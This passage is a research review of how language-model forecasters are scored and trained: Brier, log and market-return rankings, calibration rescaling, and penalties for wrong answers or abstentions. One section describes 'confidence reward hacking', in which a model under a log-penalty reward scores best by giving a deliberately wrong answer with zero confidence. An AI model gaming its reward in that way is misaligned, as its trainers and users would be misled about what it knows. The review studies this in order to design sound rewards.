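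Someone still has to decide how each question resolves. One example question in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, by Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), is whom President Trump will officially meet in 2025. Resolving it requires a rule about what counts as an official meeting. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that Polymarket, a site where people bet money on events, has repeatedly made mistaken or controversial rulings.

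The protection against leaked answers also applies only to live forecasts. To save time, many researchers test models on events that have already happened. Suppose a model gets a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If it knows that someone is grading its answer in 2025, it can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and only her death could have settled the question sooner.

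### Prophet Arena's three rankings

Yang and colleagues built Prophet Arena, a benchmark that uses live questions from Kalshi. Kalshi is an American exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if something happens. An event, such as a championship, contains one or more yes-or-no questions, called markets. Every model receives the same news sources and current prices, then gives a probability for each market. The published results cover 23 models, counting different settings of the same model separately, and 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025. About three quarters of the events were in sport. The researchers left out forecasts from the last three hours before an outcome, when access to breaking news matters more than reasoning.

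They ranked the models in three ways:

- Brier score, averaged within each event and then across events, so an event with fifty markets counts no more than an event with one.
- Calibration error, with the forecasts grouped into ten ranges of probability.
- Market return, the average payout from spending $1 on every market. The bettor buys Yes if the model's probability is above the price and No otherwise. Higher is better, and 1 means breaking even.

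The table gives eight models' results, with ranks among the 23 models and 95% margins of error where the researchers published them.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Market return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 0.184 ± 0.006 (1st) | 0.042 (4th) | 0.943 ± 0.042 (6th) |
| o3 | 0.188 ± 0.005 (4th) | 0.030 (1st) | 0.959 ± 0.109 (5th) |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 ± 0.005 (5th) | 0.043 (5th) | 0.864 ± 0.052 (20th) |
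| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 ± 0.018 (9th) | 0.054 (11th) | 0.982 ± 0.093 (1st) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 ± 0.006 (10th) | 0.041 (3rd) | 0.909 ± 0.101 (7th) |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 ± 0.007 (15th) | 0.058 (12th) | 0.970 ± 0.104 (2nd) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 ± 0.008 (19th) | 0.060 (13th) | 0.805 ± 0.040 (23rd) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 ± 0.018 (23rd) | 0.165 (23rd) | 0.884 ± 0.058 (13th) |
| Market prices | 0.187 ± 0.006 | 0.069 | 0.899 ± 0.043 |

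A different model ranks first on each of the three measures, which are Brier score, calibration and market return. Even so, the Brier and calibration rankings mostly agree, with 219 of the 253 pairs of models in the same order and a rank correlation of 0.88. Market return has a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the Brier score, and one model leads the other on all three measures in only 125 pairs.

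### Which disagreements exceed noise

Most of the differences near the top are too small to rank the models reliably. GPT-5's margin of error on the Brier score overlaps with that of every other model in the top ten. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o had higher returns than GPT-5, but their margins of error, about 0.1, are several times their leads. The researchers gave no margins for calibration error, so it is unclear whether o3's lead on that measure is real.

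The measures do agree about some models. GPT-5 beats Llama 4 Scout on all three, and the gap is larger than the margin of error on the two that have one. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B come last and second to last on both Brier score and calibration.

No two models rank in opposite orders on the Brier score and market return with clearly separate margins of error on both. The closest case is DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. DeepSeek-R1 had a much worse Brier score but earned 0.079 more per dollar. That is slightly more than the margin of error for the difference, which is about 0.07 if the two models' errors are independent. Among 253 pairs, one such result could easily be chance.

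Small differences in forecasting skill take a lot of data to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate in *Foresight Arena* that about 350 resolved predictions are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a forecaster whose Brier score is 0.02 better than the market's. Halving the difference quadruples the number required. On the same assumptions, detecting GPT-5's lead of 0.003 over the market would take more than 15,000 predictions.

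Only GPT-5, at two of its three settings, had a better Brier score than the market. The other models would have scored better by copying the market prices they had been shown.

The way researchers ask for a probability can also affect the ranking. On 100 of the events, Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of getting probabilities from five models. GPT-5 had the best Brier score under seven of them. Under the eighth, in which they asked for a yes or no ten times and used the share of yeses as the probability, its score worsened from 0.165 to 0.239 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came first.

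### Why a better Brier score may not earn more

Yang and colleagues give an example of an event with a true probability of 0.6 and a market price of 0.5. One model forecasts 0.45 and another forecasts 0.9. The first has the better expected Brier score, 0.2625 against 0.33, because 0.45 is closer to 0.6. But its forecast is below the price, so a bettor who follows it buys No and gets back an average of 80 cents per dollar. The second model's forecast is far too high, but it is above the price, as the true probability is, so a bettor who follows it buys Yes and gets back an average of $1.20 per dollar.

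This betting rule ignores how far a forecast is from the price, so market return is related to the threshold losses described earlier. Suppose each bet is $1 and the price is q. If the event happens, a bettor who bought No has missed a payout of 1/q. If it doesn't happen, a bettor who bought Yes has missed a payout of 1/(1 − q). These payouts are the threshold losses at q, 1 − q and q, each divided by q(1 − q). Ranking models by return is therefore equivalent to ranking them by a proper score that uses the market price as the threshold for each question. Mistakes at extreme prices count the most. A winning $1 bet at a price of 0.01 pays $100, so a few long shots can determine a model's average return, which helps explain the wide margins of error.

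The models would rank differently, even with the same forecasts, if the bettor were more cautious. Yang and colleagues show that a bettor who values every doubling of their money equally should divide each dollar in proportion to the model's probabilities, whatever the price. If the model gives the event probability p, they spend p on Yes and 1 − p on No. If the event happens and Yes was priced at q, they end up with p/q dollars, whose logarithm is the market's log penalty minus the model's. The same holds if the event doesn't happen, so ranking models by this bettor's average logarithmic gain gives the same ranking as the log score.

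In the example, this bettor would typically keep 97.5 cents of each dollar by following the model that said 0.45, and 74.7 cents by following the one that said 0.9. This reverses the ranking from the first bettor's returns. A market return depends on the betting strategy as well as the forecasts, so choosing a strategy amounts to choosing a score.

### Base rates, rare events and mistaken rulings

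Paleka and colleagues describe several ways common measures can mislead. Their first example is a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal a probability of 1%. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. The table shows their scores.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Brier score | Log score |
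|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| Picks five favourites | 0.0098 | 0.0085 | 0.032 |

The first forecaster knows nothing about the candidates but is perfectly calibrated. The second is more useful but less well calibrated, because one of the five favourites won, a rate of 20% rather than the forecast 10%. The second forecaster gets the better Brier and log scores.

An average Brier score can also reward skill on uncertain questions more than skill on rare events. A test might have 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. Always giving the base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for the first group and 0.0475 for the second. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly and gives 50% to all the others, for an average of (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125. Another gives the base rate for the rare events but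 scores 0.15 on the uncertain ones, for an average of (0.0475 + 0.15)/2 = 0.099. The second forecaster gets the better (lower) score, even though the first predicted every rare event.

The log score narrows this gap but doesn't reverse it. If the second forecaster's probabilities on the uncertain questions are calibrated and equally confident, their log score is 0.338, compared with 0.347 for the first. The order reverses if an evaluator measures improvement relative to the base rate in each group. The first forecaster removes all of the error on rare events and none on the others, an average of 50%, while the second removes none on rare events and 40% on the others, an average of 20%. This gives each rare question about five times the weight of an uncertain one, which makes sense if the rare events are earthquakes and the uncertain ones are football matches.

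Mistaken rulings on whether an event happened can also distort rankings. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1–5% for questions resolved by an automated search system. If 5% of rulings are wrong, a forecaster who is correctly certain that an event will happen gets the best expected score by reporting 0.95. Reporting 1 instead raises the expected penalty from 0.0475 to 0.05 under the Brier score, but from 0.199 to infinity under the log score. A ranking by log score can therefore penalize a model for reporting its correct belief about the event instead of forecasting the ruling.

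Even a strictly proper score may not reward honest forecasting when only first place counts. Paleka and colleagues imagine a series of coin tosses in which every coin is biased the same way, with a two-thirds chance of landing on one side, but nobody knows which side. The honest forecast is a 0.5 chance of heads on each toss, which gives a log score of 0.69, where lower is better. A forecaster who bets on heads by always giving it a 2/3 chance has an expected score of 0.64 if the coins favour heads and 0.87 if they favour tails, which is worse on average. But if one rival bets on heads and another on tails, one of them will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster over a long series. In a real test, the outcome of an election could affect many questions in the same way, so a model may rank first because of one lucky guess.

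Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and the log score, then comparing any system that does well on all three with the market. Prophet Arena reports the Brier score, calibration and market return, but not the log score. Reporting several measures shows where they rank models differently. Even if those measures agree, other proper scores may not, and checking them all would require a Murphy diagram.

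### When only the probability scale is wrong

A model can be good at judging which of two claims is more likely but bad at estimating their probabilities. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in leading models. They took hypotheses from published biological data, such as whether a drug increases the activity of a particular gene in one type of cancer cell. For each hypothesis, the models saw up to 16 results from related experiments and gave a probability that it was true. Half of the 6,000 test hypotheses were true.

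The table also includes two versions of Ibis0, a smaller open model that the researchers trained for this task. AUC measures only how well a model ranks true hypotheses above false ones, and higher is better.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.500 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.752 |
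| Ibis0 (states a probability) | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0 (classifier) | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.820 |

GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 had worse Brier scores than a forecaster who always says 0.5, although they were much better at telling true hypotheses from false ones. Their probabilities were mostly too low. Both versions of Ibis0 beat both models on Brier score, AUC and calibration. Which version of Ibis0 ranks higher depends on the measure, because the classifier has the better Brier score and AUC but the worse calibration.

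Igoe and colleagues then rescaled the untrained models' probabilities using Platt scaling, which passes every probability through the same rising curve, fitted to questions with known answers. This brought calibration close to Ibis0's. It could not change the AUC, because a rising curve leaves the hypotheses in the same order.

The published figures also show roughly how much rescaling could improve the Brier score. If an evaluator groups similar forecasts together, the Brier score is approximately

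reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecasts in a group and the share that came true. Resolution measures how much that share varies between groups, and uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall share of true statements. For Claude Opus 5, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.079 − 0.050 + 0.250 = 0.279, close to its actual score of 0.277. Perfect rescaling would remove the reliability term and leave 0.200. The same calculation lowers GPT-5.6-Sol from 0.288 to 0.207. Each reduction closes about three quarters of the model's gap to the better version of Ibis0. Rescaling would help somewhat less in practice, because this calculation uses the test's own answers.

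It is debatable whether a model with this fault is less truthful. The fault doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which hypothesis to test first, because it doesn't change the order. But truthfulness concerns a model's statements, and a model that assigns a 20% probability to claims that are true half the time misinforms anyone who takes the number at face value. Rescaling its probabilities would make its statements more truthful without adding any information about which claims are more likely.

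However, the right scale depends on which claims people ask about. The researchers chose the hypotheses so that half would be true. In the drug data they drew on, only about 9% of measurements showed a significant effect, and in the data on which genes cancer cells need, only 9.7% of gene and cell line combinations were positive. If one hypothesis in ten is normally true, choosing a set in which half are true multiplies the odds of each by nine, so a sound forecast of 0.10 should become 0.50. The leading models may have been giving reasonable probabilities for ordinary experiments. Claude Opus 5's results fit this explanation, since its calibration error was 0.332 on the drug data but only 0.079 on a catalogue of published genetic associations, where positive results are plentiful.

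Rescaling the models' probabilities with a curve fitted to the balanced test would make them overconfident about typical hypotheses from those experiments. Rescaling can therefore make a model's probabilities more truthful for one group of users and less truthful for another. Instructing the models to start from a probability of 0.5 improved calibration only modestly and made them worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones.

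### Raw scores and the mix of events

The choice of questions affects Brier scores even when a model's skill stays the same. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without giving them news or prices. On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. A forecaster who answered every question with the overall share that resolved Yes would have scored 0.216.

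Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183 on these questions, better than its 0.193 on Prophet Arena, where it did have news and prices. The extra information is unlikely to have made its forecasts worse. Prophet Arena had different questions, and most of them were about sport, which was Opus 4.1's worst category on Polymarket. It scored 0.205 there on sport and 0.123 on weather.

Prophet Arena's results show a similar effect. Yang and colleagues rescored five models on a smaller set with equal numbers of events in sport, entertainment, politics and other subjects. GPT-5's score improved from 0.179 to 0.128. That change is several times larger than its lead over any other model except Llama 4 Scout, but the order of the five models stayed the same.

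A raw score can even improve while a model gets worse at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't, an ability measured by resolution. Li and colleagues split an Opus model's Brier score into calibration, resolution and uncertainty for questions that resolved before 2025 and after June 2025. The score improved from 0.207 to 0.193, although resolution fell from 0.048 to 0.034. Calibration improved, but uncertainty also fell, from 0.233 to 0.215, because the later outcomes were more lopsided and so easier to guess from the base rate. The model's lead over a base-rate forecast shrank from 0.026 to 0.022.

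Comparing models on the same questions avoids much of this problem. It also makes small differences easier to detect, because both models answer the same easy and hard questions. The margins of error for Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 overlap, but when Li and colleagues compared them question by question, Opus 4.6 was worse by 0.009, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.017.

Claude Opus 4.1 also had a better Brier score than Qwen2.5-32B in all nine question categories, so it would lead on any mix of categories given to both models. But if one evaluator had tested Qwen only on weather (0.171) and another had tested Opus only on sport (0.205), Qwen would have appeared to be the better forecaster.

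## Experiments that change the scoring rule a model is trained on or told about

Models from different companies differ in size, training text and other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a scoring rule. To isolate it, some researchers have trained copies of one model on different rules, and others have changed only the rule stated in the question. These experiments test whether a model does best on a given score because it knows more or because its training suited that score.

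### One model trained on five proper scores

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to forecast news events. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output that receive higher numerical rewards. For each question, the model read news summaries from before a cutoff date and made eight forecasts, and training favoured those that scored better than the average of the eight. The copies differed only in the score that set the reward; all five had the same 7,076 training questions, the same settings and 200 training steps.

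The five scores were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two beta scores, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8). A beta score with parameters a and b gives each threshold t a weight proportional to t^(a − 1) × (1 − t)^(b − 1). Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low thresholds, with a peak at 0.125, and Beta(8,8) concentrates its weight around 0.5. All five are strictly proper, so a forecaster with settled credences would report the same numbers under each.

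The researchers tested the copies on 965 new questions, 28.5% of which resolved Yes, and scored five forecasts per question. Lower values in the table are better, except for AUC.

| Trained on | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
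| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No extra training | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Of the five copies, only the Brier-trained and log-trained ones scored best under the rule they were trained on. The Brier-trained copy also had the best spherical score, with the spherical-trained copy third, and the copy trained on Beta(8,8) had the worst Beta(8,8) score of the five.

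The reversal between the Brier and log scores is also fragile. It depends on a Brier gap of only 0.0005, and it disappears if the evaluation uses one forecast per question or the median of the five, because the Brier-trained copy then leads on both scores. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each, which vary the chance events in training. The log-trained copies had the better average on both scores, 0.1651 against 0.1662 on Brier and 0.5126 against 0.5242 on log. The Brier scores of the three log-trained copies ranged from 0.1638 to 0.1670, a spread about six times the original gap.

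The evidence that the reward affects the log score is somewhat stronger. All three log-trained copies scored better on it than all three Brier-trained copies, which would happen by chance one time in twenty if the reward made no difference.

The rewards had a clearer effect on the kinds of error the copies made. Turtel and colleagues split each copy's improvement over the original model into changes in bias, a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall; information, variation in the forecasts that tracks what happens; and noise, variation that doesn't. By their estimate, log and Brier training each cut the original model's Brier score by about 10%, with roughly 6 percentage points of that coming from reduced bias. The rest came mostly from less noise in the log-trained copy (2.6 points, against 1.3 from more information) and almost entirely from more information in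 the Brier-trained copy (3.7 points, against 0.4 from less noise). This difference between the two copies held up in the three-seed comparison.

Averaging forecasts removes noise but can't supply missing information. Taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier-trained copy's log score from 0.5185 to 0.5029, but the log-trained copy's only from 0.5132 to 0.5050. In that run, the log-trained copy was the better choice under the log score for someone who asked once, but the worse choice for someone who took the median of five answers.

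These results come from one base model and one set of questions. Average response length also ranged from about 360 tokens for the spherical-trained copy to about 2,700 for the Beta(8,8) copy, so the copies used different amounts of computing power.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

A model answering an open question chooses both its answer and its confidence, whereas a forecaster can't choose the event it has to forecast. A proper score alone therefore gives the model a bad incentive, because the model can get a perfect score for calibration by giving an absurd answer and reporting a confidence of 0.

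Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, deal with this by giving the model 1 point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier penalty for its stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports a confidence q. Its expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as derived earlier, so its expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

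The best confidence to report is q = p, the probability that the answer is right, which gives an expected score of p². Because p² increases with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its real confidence in it.

With a log penalty in place of the Brier penalty, the expected reward is

p + p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The best report is again q = p, but the expected score is then p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which does not always increase with p.

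| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward with Brier term | Expected reward with log term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | −0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | −0.193 |
| 0.7 | 0.490 | 0.089 |
| 0.9 | 0.810 | 0.575 |

Under the log version, a model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.193 if it gives that answer and reports its confidence honestly. It would score 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. Giving its best answer with honest confidence scores higher only when that answer has more than about a 65% chance of being right.

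*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and finds that it can happen when models train on real question sets. The paper shows that the Brier term is safe only if its weight is no greater than the weight of the point for a right answer. At twice that weight, for instance, the expected reward is 2p² − p, which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5. A log term can fail at any weight, because its expected penalty rises infinitely steeply from p = 0.

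Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state a confidence target with each question. They prove that, apart from added constants, every reward that avoids the problem is a weighted sum of the penalties for different targets. In Damani and colleagues' reward, a target of t has weight 2(1 − t), so lower targets get more weight.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. On the ordinary version of this question set, a copy rewarded only for right answers got 63.0% right, and the copy trained with the combined reward got 62.1%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.37 and 0.21. The copy with the combined reward was therefore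 much better by Brier score, despite being slightly less accurate.

Most of that Brier gap came from how the first copy reported its confidence. The researchers trained a second program to estimate the chance that each of the first copy's answers was right. When they scored those estimates instead, keeping the answers the same, the Brier score fell to 0.22.

### Training under different penalties

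In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the CRAG question set with two different rewards, supplying retrieved documents with each question. The first reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The second was the same except that an abstention scored 0. The copy trained on the first reward got 60.3% of questions right and 39.5% wrong, so it almost never abstained. The copy trained on the second got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong.

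Wei and colleagues measure what they call truthfulness by subtracting the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones, which sets the error penalty k at 1. On this measure, the second copy scores 37.2 and the first scores 20.8. The two tie at k = (60.3 − 56.6)/(39.5 − 19.4), or about 0.18, so the first copy leads only for someone who would accept more than five extra errors for one extra right answer.

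They also varied the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention r, answering scores better on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 therefore correspond to confidence thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, or to error penalties of 1/3, 1 and 3 when abstaining earns 0. The last three columns of the table show each copy's score at those penalties, in points per hundred questions.

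| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | k = 1/3 | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 48.7 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 50.1 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 45.2 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 strikes the best balance, but they judged the three copies at k = 1, the penalty that the neutral reward trains for. Once k exceeds about 1.7, the copy rewarded for abstaining scores higher. However, the neutral copy also scores best at k = 1/3, where a copy trained for that penalty should have beaten it, so matching the training penalty to the test penalty doesn't always help.

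Wei and colleagues checked whether their method's lead depended on the evaluation formula. They rescored it with abstentions worth −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and it scored 25.2, 37.2 and 49.2. The best of the four alternatives in that comparison scored 5.9, 15.2 and 24.5, so the method led by at least 19 points under all three formulas.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained copies of another small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on hard competition mathematics problems. They gave each copy a different penalty for wrong answers during training, then scored every copy at every penalty. The figures are average points per problem, with the best in each column in bold.

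| Penalty in training | Test k = 0 | Test k = 1 | Test k = 2 | Test k = 5 | Test k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.890** | 0.781 | 0.671 | 0.344 | −0.202 |
| 1 | 0.883 | **0.818** | **0.753** | 0.558 | 0.233 |
| 2 | 0.868 | 0.809 | 0.749 | **0.571** | 0.273 |
| 5 | 0.841 | 0.785 | 0.729 | 0.561 | 0.282 |
| 10 | 0.640 | 0.615 | 0.591 | 0.516 | **0.392** |

The five copies began as the same model and trained on the same problems, yet the one that ranks first when errors carry no penalty ranks last at a penalty of 10. In a separate set of repeated tests, the share of wrong answers fell from 11.4% for the copy trained without a penalty to 2.75% for the copy trained with a penalty of 10, while abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 had learned to withhold doubtful answers, many of which were right, so an evaluator who tested only at k = 10 might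 wrongly conclude that it was the best at mathematics.

Training with a penalty for wrong answers can also make a model abstain too often. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes an experiment with a model that answered 70.1% of problems correctly before training. At that accuracy, answering is worthwhile on average if the penalty is below 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. After training with a quarter of this break-even penalty, the model abstained on only 1–3% of new problems. With four times the break-even penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem that it had originally solved in all eight attempts. With 1.25 times the break-even penalty, it still answered 94%, because its accuracy had improved enough during training to make answering worthwhile.

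*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) offers an explanation for this kind of collapse. The chance that a model answers, a, depends on an internal value through an S-shaped curve with slope a(1 − a). The slope is 0.25 when the chance is one half but only about 0.01 when it is 1 in 100, so once a model rarely answers, the reward has little effect on its behaviour. The small slope also weakens the part of training that normally keeps a model close to its original version. A model in this state would score about 0 at any penalty, however many questions it could answer correctly.

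### Telling a model the penalty

Stating the penalty in the question and letting the model adjust would take much less work than training the model on it. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this on 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with questions from three existing tests. The models could answer "I don't know" for 0 points. Some prompts set no penalty for a wrong answer. The others set a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and told the models to maximize their expected reward.

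No model abstained on any of the 1,273 multiple-choice medical questions under any of the five conditions. Between 6% and 36% of their answers were wrong. At a penalty of 100, even a model that got 94% right and 6% wrong would lose about five points per question, while declining every question would score 0. The models also rarely abstained on school mathematics. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 identified a question about salaries as ambiguous, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, and then gave a wrong number.

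Some models did abstain more often when penalized for wrong answers on a harder test of graduate-level science. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of questions without a penalty and 20.8% at a penalty of 100, while DeepSeek's chat model went from 1.6% to 10.9%. At that penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but both still answered most of the questions.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. Varying the penalty for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100 had almost no effect on how often the models abstained or on the confidence they stated. Telling the models to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer changed very little.

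The wording of the instructions can matter far more than the size of the penalty. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the right option from multiple-choice mathematics questions, so that abstaining was always the best response. They looked at questions that each model had consistently answered correctly when the right option was there. GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option 13.1% of the time at a penalty of 0.5 and 13.2% at a penalty of 2. When the instructions stated only the penalties, without mentioning that every option might be wrong, the rate rose to 23.5%. The same change in wording raised Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate from 9.1% to 31.2%.

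The flat response to the penalty is a less serious failing here than in the other studies. The size of the penalty should make no difference, because a model should always abstain if it detects that no option is right and has no basis for abstaining if it doesn't. The effect of the wording is harder to justify, because the questions and the best response were the same under both wordings.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the two influences directly. The main test used 12 versions of four small open models, taken from different stages of their training, and 500 short factual questions. The instructions stated a confidence target, following Kalai and colleagues' scheme. At a target of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding one line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

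The target itself had almost no effect. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it. The models also abstained at one target but answered at a higher one on between 1% and 40% of questions, depending on the model, which is inconsistent if the model's confidence stays the same.

Moon then removed the need for a model to judge its own confidence by stating in the instructions the chance that a proposed answer was right. The model only had to decide whether to give that answer. On a scale where 1 means switching exactly when the rule requires and 0 means ignoring the target, the 12 models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to answer questions themselves, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstentions by only about 3 points.

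A comparison between models can depend heavily on the extra line. At a target of 0.75 without the line, the final version of OLMo 3 abstained on 70% of the questions and the final version of Tulu 3 abstained on 4%. With the line, they abstained on 97% and 76%. Someone who saw only the first pair of figures would think OLMo 3 was much more cautious than Tulu 3.

Training on stated targets helped only partly. Moon trained OLMo 3 to follow targets of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at an untrained target of 0.3, where it should have answered more. At a target of 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding a request to keep the reply to a few words raised this to over 90%. A version trained on four targets answered less as the target rose, but the same request had the same effect on it. Mohamadi and colleagues also found a limited effect when they trained one model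 with a stated penalty that varied from problem to problem. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 points between penalties of 0 and 10, compared with 34 points across the copies trained on separate penalties.

These results may not hold for the strongest current models. Moon's largest models had 32 billion parameters, and Mohamadi and colleagues tested models that newer ones have long since outperformed. Moon also reports that four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' test abstained more as the target rose. But at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, Moon reports, all four still scored below a model that always abstains.

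### Knowledge and the decision to answer

A poor score under a stated penalty could mean that a model can't tell which of its answers are doubtful, or that it can tell but answers anyway. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of the second in ten open models. Before a model wrote anything, its internal activity usually distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as a failure of control rather than knowledge.

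An evaluator can separate the two by making the decision for the model. Wang and colleagues collected each model's answer and stated confidence, then counted the answer only if the confidence was above k/(1 + k). The table shows the effect for four models on very hard academic questions, with penalties of 10 or more. Scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty, and higher is better.

| Model | Model decides | Threshold applied afterwards |
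|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |

Applying the threshold completely reverses the order of these four. GPT-5-nano, the weakest of them when it made its own decisions, came first of all ten models. But its score is still slightly below 0, so a program that declined every question would have beaten it. GPT-5-nano gained because its stated confidence was low, about 0.5 on average, so the threshold removed most of its answers. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 0.89 on questions it mostly got wrong. The second column is a fairer test of stated confidence than the first, but on a test this hard it rewards a model for stating low confidence on every question.

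Applying a threshold from outside also requires confidence figures that match how often the model is right. Moon asked each of the 12 models whether its answer was true, then adjusted the probabilities using questions with known answers. At a target of 0.5, the threshold let through answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. This scored better than the "I abstain" line, with which the models answered only 7% of the questions. When the adjustment and the test used different question sets, the result depended on which set was used for the adjustment. At a target of 0.75, probabilities adjusted on general trivia did worse than always abstaining when applied to questions about more obscure subjects.

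An evaluator comparing what two models know has good reason to separate knowledge from the decision to answer, because a model that doesn't adjust its answers to a penalty may know as much as one that does. But truthfulness depends on what a model says, so in a comparison of truthfulness, a failure to abstain is part of the result. That result applies only to the instructions used in the test, and adding a single line to them can change how often a model answers by 70 percentage points or more.
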